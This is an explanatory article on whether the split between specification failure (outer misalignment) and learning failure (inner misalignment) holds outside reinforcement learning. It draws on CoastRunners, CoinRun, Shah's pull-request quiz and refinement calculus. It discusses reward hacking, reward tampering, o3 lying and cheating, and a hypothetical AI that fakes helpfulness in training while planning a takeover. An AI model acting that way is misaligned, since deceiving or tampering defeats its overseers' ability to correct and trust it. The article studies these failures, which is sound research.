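# Does the split between specification failure and learning failure survive outside reinforcement learning?

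## What are specification failure and learning failure?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Researchers in the field commonly sort failures into two kinds. In a specification failure, the designers gave the building process an objective that does not capture what they wanted. In a learning failure, the objective was sound, but the process produced a system that does not meet it. Specification failure is also called outer misalignment, and learning failure is also called inner misalignment, though many authors use "inner misalignment" more narrowly.

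The intent (R) is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The written objective (S) is what the building process receives to satisfy or optimise, and the produced system (P) is the result. A specification failure is a gap between R and S, and it calls for a better objective. A learning failure is a gap between S and P, and it calls for better training, such as more varied data or a different learning method.

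Researchers drew this split mostly with reinforcement learning in mind, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. But many AI systems are developed in other ways, such as by predicting text, imitating examples, searching through plans or simulated evolution. The split may not carry over to them.

### How a system learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts the parameters by running the network on example situations, computing a number called the loss that measures how badly the network did, and changing the parameters slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this process, often millions of times.

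In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, such as a video game. The network's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. A reward function, usually a piece of code, returns a number after each action, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total of these numbers. Designers can write the reward function by hand, or they can train another neural network to predict how a human would rate the behaviour (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*).

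Training covers only some of the situations that a system will meet in use, and the difference between the two sets of situations is called distribution shift. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows why this causes trouble. Let f_θ be the function that the network computes when its parameters have the values θ, and let s(f_θ, D_train) be its score on the training data D_train. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on D_train but behave differently on the new data D_test. The training score then gives no reason to prefer either. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and partly on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning process favour one solution over others that fit its data equally well.

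Inductive bias is hard to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and one shape in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which they reached first. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and goals learned early in training persisted after later training on a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had found the opposite in a similar test. Their agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with pursuing either yellow things or lines, so something other than the rewards must have determined the choice.

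### The boat and the coin

The standard example of specification failure comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, and most people take its aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and trained an agent to maximise it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course in the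 normal way.

That last fact shows that this is a specification failure: P meets S, but S misses R. Circling really is better than racing by the written objective, so the training worked, and a stronger training method would, if anything, find the lagoon more reliably. Researchers use "specification gaming" or "reward hacking" to describe behavior that scores well on the written objective in a way that defeats the intent. DeepMind (2020) traces the fault to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps along the way to make a task easier to learn. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that an agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it, so a closed loop adds nothing to its total.

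The standard example of learning failure comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies between them. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues kept that reward, trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

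Here the reward function is correct on the new levels: an agent that runs past the coin gets nothing for it. S matches R, and P falls short of S. (People disagree about whether the choice of training levels is part of the specification.) During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and the agents learned the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents' goal was the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent continued rightwards through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

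The raw success rates in this experiment can be misleading. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training on 100,000 levels, the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of cases, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. An agent that is not seeking coins will still hit some by accident, and the small advantage over the baseline may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Names for the split

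The standard definitions of outer and inner alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible systems. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal.

Their inner alignment problem concerns a special case, in which the trained network is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. In their toy example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching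 a door in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door there earns the same reward as reaching something red, so if the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for either.

Many trained networks may contain no such search, and a runner that ignores coins has gone wrong either way. Hubinger and colleagues have a looser notion that covers the general case, the behavioral objective, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to optimise. They warn that it can be empty, since even a bottle cap has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

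Shah and colleagues use three terms from Ortega and colleagues (2018). The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the blueprint actually used to build the system, and the revealed specification is the one that best describes what then happens. A mismatch between the ideal and design specifications is outer misalignment, and a mismatch between the design and revealed specifications is inner misalignment. Neither definition requires the system to perform an internal search.

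| | Intent (R) | Written objective (S) | What the produced system (P) pursues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger and colleagues | the programmers' intended goal | base objective | mesa-objective, or more loosely behavioral objective |
| Shah and colleagues, after Ortega and colleagues | ideal | design | revealed |
| Langosco and colleagues | intended objective | intended objective | behavioral objective |

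Langosco and colleagues use one name for both R and S because they assume that the reward is correct. This assumption lets them isolate a particular learning failure, goal misgeneralization. They define it as occurring when an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward.

"Appearing to optimise" needs a test, and theirs compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of one run. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward function r. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule d with no goal. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over the candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

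p_agt(τ) = Σ_r p_agt(τ | r) η_agt(r)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its runs. This test worked as hoped in a small grid world, where the computation is feasible. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 to one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so the judgment about CoinRun is based on watching what the agents do.

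Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without referring to rewards. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if, without any tuning, the behaviour can be interpreted as doing that task. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Langosco and colleagues do not require the model to be capable of the intended task.

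One of their examples shows what the definition leaves out. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept accumulating negative reward, although it could observe the reward. This is goal misgeneralization. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck is a learning failure in the broad sense, since P no longer satisfies S, but it is a failure of capability, and it did much less harm than following the wrong bot.

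### Why reinforcement learning suits the split

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is a program separate from the policy, so we can use it to score a strange piece of behaviour even in a situation that never came up in training. The reward is at fault if it is high for bad behaviour, as with the boat, and the learning is at fault if the reward is low for competent but unwanted behaviour, as with the runner. Richard Ngo (2022) sorts failures this way in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, and adds that the method depends on being able to evaluate the original reward function in the new environment. That is easy enough when a program trained to play Go against an AI meets a human opponent. When a system moves from a simulation to the real world, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and the line between the two failures blurs.

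*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that relies heavily on a separate reward function. The theorem can be illustrated with a true goal, such as "go to the cheese", and a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the corner. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy can lose reward in a fraction α of the training mazes. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in these mazes and nothing in the others, so on average it loses at most α. Training finds policies whose scores are within some tolerance ε of the best score. If α ≤ ε, the proxy-seeking policy is within that tolerance, so training may find it. That policy can then do very badly in use if mazes where the two goals differ are common there. The paper explicitly assumes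 that the reward is reliable in those mazes, which are rare in training.

Reinforcement learning also makes it possible to tell goals apart from knowledge. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capabilities with understanding how the environment works, and goals with understanding the reward function. They think the two are much harder to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, show why the separation matters. They consider a policy that plans with two learned models, one of what each action leads to and one of how much reward each outcome brings. Improving the model of the environment should reduce mistakes. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can lead to worse outcomes, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

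None of this shows that the split requires reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues write that their model of misgeneralization applies to any learning system, and one of their examples is a language model that learned from a few worked dialogues to ask redundant questions. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a plain-language summary by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), repeats the point. Ngo is more cautious. He thinks the same concepts could apply if "model" replaces "policy" and "loss function" replaces "reward function", but he calls the extent to which the inner alignment problem will appear outside reinforcement learning "an important open question". These positions are compatible, because a definition can apply to every learning system even if the failure it describes is common in some and rare in others. A definition of goal misgeneralization also doesn't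 guarantee that one can always distinguish it from a bad specification.

### Four conditions for a clean split

For a given way of building systems, the split is clean if four conditions hold.

1. One can identify the written objective apart from the produced system. In CoinRun the reward code and the trained network are different objects, and a designer could replace either and keep the other.

2. The written objective gives a verdict on new inputs. CoinRun's reward function still returns a number when the coin has moved, and without that number nobody could say that the agent had fallen short of its objective.

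3. Every failure falls on at least one side. This looks like simple logic: if S captures R and P meets S, then P does what the designers wanted. A hard case is reward tampering, in which an agent seizes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. Ngo puts it in a category of its own, while Bengio and colleagues regard it as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

4. No failure falls on both sides, or else one can measure the shares. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system can have an imperfect objective and then also generalise badly from it. Ngo accepts that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to every action a policy takes, and suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the failure belongs mainly to the specification. If the misbehaviour would have survived almost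 any correction, it belongs mainly to the learning.

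## Does the split hold within reinforcement learning?

Researchers still use the split as a standard way to explain misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, calls the two halves goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

The split works well in reinforcement learning, but only under certain conditions. In CoastRunners and CoinRun, the reward comes from a fixed program the agent does not alter, and a single fault explains the failure. In other cases, people supply the rewards, a capable agent may be able to influence them, and a poor reward can combine with poor generalisation. Researchers may then disagree about how to classify a failure even when they agree on what happened. The split should not have to work better outside reinforcement learning than it does within it.

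### The pull-request quiz

In 2023 Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, published a quiz that he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. It concerns an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Human programmers check each pull request and merge it if it is useful, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. During training the programmers always judge correctly.

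The quiz has two versions of the story. In the short version, once the AI is in use, it builds farms where humans must spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. In the long version, the AI had also noticed during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to make the humans think it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

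Most of the researchers called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the long version inner misalignment. But the long version only adds detail to the short one, so if that detail makes the case clearly inner misalignment, the short version must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

Shah suggests that people may go by what a story emphasises. The training process seems to be at fault in the short version, which describes only that process and the outcome, while the learned model seems to be at fault in the long version, which describes the AI's thinking. This heuristic can't sort failures reliably, because in most of them training produces a misaligned model and that model's reasoning leads to harm. Another possibility is that people thought deception unlikely when they heard the short version, which would make their two answers consistent. One reader of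 the quiz said this was roughly their own reasoning, but Shah doubts that it explains most of the answers. He also found that people changed their minds quickly in discussion, so the quiz is better evidence of quick intuitions than of considered judgments.

### What the definitions leave open

The definitions from Ortega and colleagues compare the intent, the written objective and the behaviour. To apply them to the farms, we need to know what the written objective was. If it was "how well the pull request implements the feature, as judged by a programmer", the useless print statements score badly, so the learning failed. If it was "the probability that a programmer clicks merge", the farms score very well, so the specification failed. Both descriptions fit every reward the AI received in training. To choose between them, we have to decide what reward the programmers would have given in a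 situation that never arose. CoinRun avoids this problem because anyone can run the reward code on a new level.

Shah and colleagues found a real case of the problem in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. GPT-3, which lacked this fine-tuning, had responded to the same prompt with a list of other questions. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization. If training contained few harmful questions, a model that always gave informative answers would have earned about as much reward as one that made an exception for harmful requests. However, the raters were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred the harmful answer to a refusal, in which case the feedback was at fault. One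 of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters had preferred such answers and others had not. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was "still unclear". Asking the raters again might not settle it, since the written objective may contain conflicting verdicts.

Outsiders often know even less about what training rewarded. OpenAI's o3 lied and cheated in ways that many people called reward hacking. Steven Byrnes questioned that label in *steve2152's Shortform* (2025), because bad behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it earns a high reward, and training may never have rewarded o3's lying and cheating.

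Hypothetical rewards also seem an odd basis for explaining what a trained system does, because a reward that nobody gave during training had no effect on the system. Shah accepts this causal objection. If the feedback would have been wrong only in situations that training never included, correcting it would not change the system.

He therefore considers a definition based only on the feedback the system received. The failure is outer misalignment if that feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if it was good but the system still generalised badly. The labels now match the remedies, which are to correct the feedback for outer misalignment and to vary the training situations for inner misalignment. But the definition depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful pull requests and no others, both versions of the story are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding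 useful pull requests only when the AI wrote them for good reasons, the long version is outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded deception. The short version is then ambiguous, because it leaves out the AI's reasons.

This definition also seems to miss some failures, since a very capable AI might cause a catastrophe during training, with good feedback and no distribution shift. Shah's answer is to treat the moment when the AI began to carry out its plan as the end of training and the start of use. The definition then covers every case, but the boundary between training and use depends on when the failure happened.

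A root-cause definition classifies a failure by whether bad feedback or bad generalisation was mainly responsible. Shah thinks this works better as an intuitive guide, but often no single root cause exists. He recommends not trying to sort every failure, though he accepts that CoastRunners and CoinRun are clear cases. He would rather use the two ideas to plan how to build a safe system, by deciding what good feedback is, creating a process that provides it, and then looking for new situations in which the system behaves badly.

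### Would perfect training leave only specification failures?

John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that a successful optimiser would leave only specification failures, and applies the argument to cases as varied as deceptive AI and human birth control. Suppose that training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, where r_t is the reward at step t and the average is over the training situations:

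π* = argmax_π E_train[Σ_t r_t]

If the resulting system behaves badly in use, it may still be optimal by this formula, in which case the objective is at fault for giving a bad system the highest score. Otherwise, training did not fully optimise the objective. So if the objective is sound, only incomplete optimisation can cause a failure. The argument also covers the deceptive AI in the pull-request quiz. If it earned the highest possible score in training and then did harm, the objective gave the highest score to a harmful system.

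This reasoning is valid, but it counts the training situations as part of the objective. The agent's failure in CoinRun then becomes a specification failure, because the reward and the levels together did not determine that the agent should seek coins.

Ngo objected that this would turn almost every problem into a specification failure, because training situations never exactly match those in use and designers cannot simulate every danger in advance. Any mistake that appears only in use would count as a specification failure. He wanted "outer alignment" to describe the choice of reward function alone. Wentworth replied that designers only need training methods that cope with the relevant differences between training and use, such as methods that learn causes instead of correlations.

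After the discussion, Wentworth restated his argument using the other side's definitions, which he found reasonable but badly named:

good objective + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ aligned system

Here "good objective" means the reward function alone, not the training situations. Generalisation error and incomplete optimisation are both learning failures in the broad sense, but they need different remedies. The CoinRun agent needed more varied levels, because the reward on the original levels would not have led even a stronger optimiser to favour the coin. An agent that performs badly even on its training levels may need a stronger optimiser.

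*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates the errors in a similar way. To isolate misspecification, it assumes the system satisfies its objective over the whole population of cases, with an unrestricted choice of models and no limits on computation. An error can remain even then, because human preferences are vague and depend on context, while a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function.

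Defining a good objective without mentioning the training situations is harder than it looks. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed that an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. Wentworth asked which situations the unlimited data would come from. He gave the example of predicting cancer from medical scans. Patients with and without cancer may have identical scans, so the best prediction depends on which group is more common. If the proportions differ between training and use, a model can learn the wrong answer even from unlimited training data. Hubinger replied that for reinforcement learning, "optimal" should refer to the environment that the system actually encounters, including in use. That works if the reward function applies throughout that environment.

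### How much blame belongs to each side?

Ngo's causal test measures how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent a failure, without relying on hypothetical rewards in new situations. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, he suggests that researchers might apply it by tracing misbehaviour back to particular pieces of training data.

But correcting the rewards is only one possible repair. A warehouse robot might have a reward that puts too much weight on speed, and might also have learned to ignore a warning light that was rarely on during training. Speeding or ignoring the light alone causes some damage, but a robot that does both has serious collisions.

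| What the designers repair | Cost of damage in use |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 |
| Only the objective | 2 |
| Only the learner | 2 |
| Both | 0 |

If the designers repair the objective first, the damage falls from 10 to 2, and repairing the learner then removes the remaining 2. The objective seems responsible for 8. If they repair the learner first, the learner seems responsible for 8. Each fault alone would cause 2, and the other 6 comes from the combination. We could average the two orders and assign 5 to each fault, but that is a rule for sharing blame and does not identify a main cause.

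The order of repair would not matter if the costs were additive. For example, if the cost were 4 with only the objective repaired and 6 with only the learner repaired, repairing the objective would remove 6 in either order, and repairing the learner would remove 4.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found specification and learning faults together. They adapted a set of small grid environments for language models. The reward that the agent observes differs from a hidden measure of what the designers want in the "specification" environments, and matches it in the "robustness" environments. Training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. The reward was faulty by design, but Çağatan and Zhao also blame poor exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding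 strategy early and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration and a training term that favours varied behaviour did not solve the problem, so it is unclear how much improving exploration would have helped.

Two faults can also cancel each other out. In an environment that tests whether agents resist being switched off, an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged −1.64 on the observed reward, out of a possible 40 or so, and 41.27 on the hidden measure, roughly the maximum. The model had mistaken the tile that switches it off for an item to collect and walked into it. Making it better at earning the observed reward could therefore have made it less safe.

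Ngo also applies the causal test to a system's internal goals, which he defines as representations of outcomes that strongly correlate with how the system values those outcomes. A misaligned goal is a specification failure to the extent that different training rewards would have prevented it. If designers could base rewards on a network's internal activity as well as its actions, they could prevent more misaligned goals by changing the rewards, so more failures would count as specification failures. Ngo welcomes this because he thinks reward failures are easier to understand and fix.

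Ngo extends the idea to systems that keep learning while in use. If new rewards could have corrected a system's goal quickly enough to prevent a disaster, the main fault was in the choice of those rewards. If the goal is hard to correct, the cause may lie in earlier rewards or in inductive bias. There is no natural cut-off between a goal that takes ten training updates to change and one that takes 100,000, and he treats the difference as a matter of degree.

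### Does the objective have to express the intent?

Shah and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, both keep outer and inner alignment as parts of a plan. In Christiano's version, designers first develop an objective that captures what humans want, then build a system that pursues it. Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that both steps are unnecessary and may be harder than the original problem.

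Turner compares a loss function to a sculptor's chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Each training update changes the network a little, and what matters is the network that results. Similarly, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. The reward helps produce the right behaviour, even though lifted paws are not what the trainer ultimately wants.

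In another of his examples, a person watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button when it seems to reach a gold coin. A convincing fake video could fool this person, so the reward process does not fully capture the intent. But training might still produce an AI that pursues gold coins and does not try to fake videos. The written objective would then differ from both the designers' intent and what the AI pursues, yet the AI would do what its designers wanted. Meeting a sound objective is therefore sufficient for success but not necessary.

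On the chisel view, designers have to predict how training shapes goals, and the conflicting results on colour and shape suggest that they cannot yet do this well. Rewarding intermediate steps can also backfire, as it did with the boat. Turner doubts that a precise theory will arrive in time, though he expects progress from studying the learning process directly. He also accepts that designers can simply reward winning in a game such as chess, which has a clear winning condition.

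In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), Steven Byrnes defends the split as "an excellent starting point" for reinforcement learning agents that judge a plan with a learned value function, which predicts how much reward the plan will bring. Outer alignment means that the reward function agrees with the designers' intentions, and inner alignment means that the value function agrees with the reward function. The gap between the two functions matters because the agent uses the value function before it acts. As Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025), the reward function can correct a bad prediction only after the agent acts, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to edit the reward function.

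Byrnes limits this defence to what he calls behaviorist rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. If a tool for reading the agent's thoughts also affects the reward, failures sometimes can't be sorted into outer and inner, because the tool connects the designers' intentions directly to the agent's goals. Nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist. But Byrnes believes such rewards would lead to dangerously misaligned systems if AI became capable enough, so the split works best for a kind of reward he would avoid.

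Judging only outward behaviour does not guarantee a clear split either. The programmers in the quiz judge only the pull requests, and the case is still ambiguous. Byrnes's definitions avoid this ambiguity because he assumes the reward function is source code, which gives a definite answer in new situations.

### Reward tampering

Even a reward function written in code may not settle the matter if the agent can change the code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent might alter the reward function, alter the feedback used to train that function, or corrupt the function's inputs. The definition excludes gaming, in which an agent, like the boat, exploits a flawed reward function without interfering with it. *Scalable agent alignment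 via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a better reward model can in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model.

Everitt and colleagues treat tampering as an outer alignment problem, which neither Ngo nor Bengio and colleagues do. They disagree because "the reward function" has two meanings. In one of Everitt and colleagues' environments, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose an agent edits the program that computes the reward so that rocks count as diamonds and diamonds as rocks, then pushes three rocks into the area. The edited program returns 3, but the original would have returned −3. If the written objective is the original program, the agent has done badly by it, so this is a learning failure. If the written objective is whatever number the machine delivers, the agent has done well, so this is a specification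 failure.

Turner argues that no reward process in the physical world can be safe to maximise in the latter sense, because an agent with enough control could always raise its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Penalising the interference would not necessarily help, since an agent that was penalised once and then received the maximum reward for a million steps would still get more total reward than if it had not interfered.

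Designers can avoid some of this by choosing which meaning of the written objective applies. Everitt and colleagues study agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function, so an agent that values diamonds has no reason to make itself value rocks. The written objective is then a particular function rather than the output of a machine.

The same choice is missing from the pull-request quiz. The AI on the farms may leave the reward software alone, but it takes control of the people who operate that software. Ngo says that manipulating human supervisors could count as tampering, though he thinks it is similar enough to other misbehaviour that the two usual categories are mostly sufficient. Applying those categories here requires the designers to say whether the objective was the programmers' free judgment or the click on the merge button.

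## What does program refinement say about the split?

Programmers faced a similar split long before alignment researchers did. A client describes what a program should do, and a programmer writes it. If the client is unhappy with the result, either the description was wrong or the program does not match it. In formal methods, a branch of computer science, people write these descriptions, called specifications, in mathematics so they can prove that a program meets them.

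Refinement defines exactly what it means to meet a specification. A program P refines a specification S, written S ⊑ P, if P meets every guarantee in S, so anyone relying on S can use P instead. A specification failure then means that S does not refine the requirements R (R ⋢ S), and a learning failure means that P does not refine S (S ⋢ P).

### Preconditions and postconditions

Carroll Morgan, in *Programming from Specifications* (1990), treats a specification as a contract between client and programmer. The precondition describes the starting situations in which the contract applies, and the postcondition describes the result that the program must then deliver. One of his examples asks for a square root of x, provided that x lies between 0 and some upper limit. With a limit of 9, the contract is

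[0 ≤ x ≤ 9, y² = x]

This leaves the programmer free in two ways. If x is 10, the precondition is false and the program may do anything, including run forever. If x is 4, the program may set y to 2 or to −2, and the client cannot rely on getting a particular one. Computer scientists call this second freedom nondeterminism, but it need not involve chance. The programmer can make the choice in whatever way is convenient.

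Morgan gives two laws for improving a contract from the client's point of view. The first strengthens the postcondition, for example by also requiring y ≥ 0, and the second weakens the precondition, for example by accepting every x ≥ 0. In both cases the new contract refines the old one, because it still guarantees everything the old one did. But no program can meet a contract that requires a real square root of every real number, including the negative ones, and Morgan calls such a contract infeasible.

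### Weakest preconditions

To define refinement exactly, we need a way to state what a program guarantees. Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) introduced the weakest precondition, which does this. For a program A and a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition wp(A, Q) holds in exactly those starting states from which A is certain to finish with Q true.

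Suppose a program should set m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition is

(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y

The instruction "set m to x" achieves this exactly when x ≥ y. For an instruction of this kind, we find the weakest precondition by replacing m with x in the postcondition. This gives (x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y, which simplifies to x ≥ y. By the same calculation, "set m to y" works exactly when y ≥ x. Dijkstra combined the two into a program that may use the first instruction if x ≥ y and the second if y ≥ x. When x and y are equal, it may use either, and the result is the same.

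Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, use weakest preconditions to define refinement:

S ⊑ P if, for every postcondition Q, wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(P, Q)

This means that, from any given starting state, P guarantees everything S guarantees. The definition also covers specifications, because they have weakest preconditions too. wp([pre, post], Q) holds when pre is true and every result that satisfies post also satisfies Q. Morgan and colleagues credit R.-J. Back with first adding specifications to Dijkstra's programming language. They also prove that a program meets the contract [pre, post], in the ordinary sense, exactly when it refines [pre, post].

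One of their examples compares two programs that change a whole number x. Program A may halve x if x is even, and may divide x by 3 if x is a multiple of 3. If x is neither, A guarantees nothing. Program B halves x if x is even, and otherwise divides it by 3 and rounds down.

| Starting value of x | Result of A | Result of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 or 2 | 3 |
| 7 | no guarantee | 2 |
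| 9 | 3 | 3 |

B refines A. For the postcondition x = 3, A is certain to succeed only from 9, because from 6 it might produce 2 instead. B is certain to succeed from 6, 9 and 11. Every starting value that works for A also works for B, and the same is true for every other postcondition. B removes the choice of results that A allowed at 6 and adds a result at 7, where A guaranteed none.

### Why every failure falls on at least one side

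Suppose that S refines R and P refines S. Then for every postcondition Q,

wp(R, Q) ⇒ wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(P, Q)

so P refines R. In other words, refinement is transitive. Turning the statement around gives

R ⋢ P ⇒ (R ⋢ S or S ⋢ P)

If a system does not do what its designers wanted (R), then the written objective fails to capture R, or the system fails to meet the written objective, or both. This proves the third condition for a clean split, that every failure falls on at least one side. Wentworth's argument that a sound objective can lead to bad results only through incomplete optimisation has the same structure. R need not be written down for the proof to hold, but it must be definite enough to guarantee particular results from particular starting states.

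Engineers use transitivity to break a long proof into short ones. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (Absar, 2026) describes software that translates AI models into instructions for particular chips. A matrix multiplication passes through several forms, first becoming a set of loops and eventually machine code. If each form refines the one before it, the machine code refines the original operation. The system uses ordinary code and tests instead of proofs.

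The "or" in the result allows both faults at once. Suppose designers want a heater to keep a room at 20 or 21 degrees but mistakenly write "21 or 22".

| Temperature the heater keeps | Meets S (21 or 22)? | Meets R (20 or 21)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | no | yes |
| 21 | yes | yes |
| 22 | yes | no |
| 23 | no | no |

The specification is wrong in every row because it allows 22 degrees. When the room is at 22, that is the only fault. At 23, the heater also fails to meet the specification. Refinement is a yes-or-no test, so we can't use it to divide the blame between the two faults. We also can't say whether fixing the heater alone would have helped, because a heater that met the specification might have kept the room at 21 or at 22.

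At 21 degrees the designers get what they want from a bad specification, the possibility Turner stresses in his critique of the split. At 20 degrees they get it because two mistakes happen to cancel.

Wayne's *Specification Refinement* gives a software example of a good program that meets a bad specification. Program P refines specification S if S allows every run of P. In the intended design, two processes each add 1 to a shared counter, so the total is 2. In a faulty version, each process reads the counter in one step and writes the new value in another. Both may read 0 before either writes, and then both write 1, so one addition is lost. A third version uses a lock to prevent one process from reading until the other has finished. The locked version refines the intended design, but it also refines the faulty one, because the faulty version allows every run of the locked version. A programmer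 given the faulty version as the specification could therefore have met it with a correct program.

S can capture the intent without being identical to R. If the designers had written "exactly 21", the specification would have been stricter than they needed, and R ⊑ S would hold. A heater that kept the room at 20 would then be a learning failure, even though it satisfied R.

Two extreme specifications show how much the classification of a failure depends on S. The first has a precondition that is never true, so it requires nothing of the program. Every program refines it, and every failure is therefore a specification failure. The second requires an impossible result. It refines every R, because wp(S, Q) is true for every Q, and no program can meet it. By the definitions, every failure is then a learning failure, although the designers were at fault for asking for the impossible. A requirement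 that an assistant answer every question fully and also never reveal dangerous information has this defect for some questions. So designers need to check separately that a specification is feasible, which Morgan defines as allowing some result from every starting state that satisfies the precondition.

### Validation and verification

Software engineers have a name for checking each half of the split: verification checks the system against the specification, and validation checks the specification against the intent. Jacquot and Mashkoor (2018) write in *The Role of Validation in Refinement-Based Formal Software Development* that verification shows that developers have "built the software right" but not that they have "built the right software". A computer can check a proof that S ⊑ P, but validation needs human judgment because the intent may exist only in people's heads.

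Jacquot and Mashkoor give the example of a cash machine. A specification can list everything the machine takes in and gives out, and still leave open whether the customer gets the card or the cash first. The first machines gave the cash before the card, but later ones return the card first. Jacquot and Mashkoor think this is likely because customers had been taking their money and forgetting their cards.

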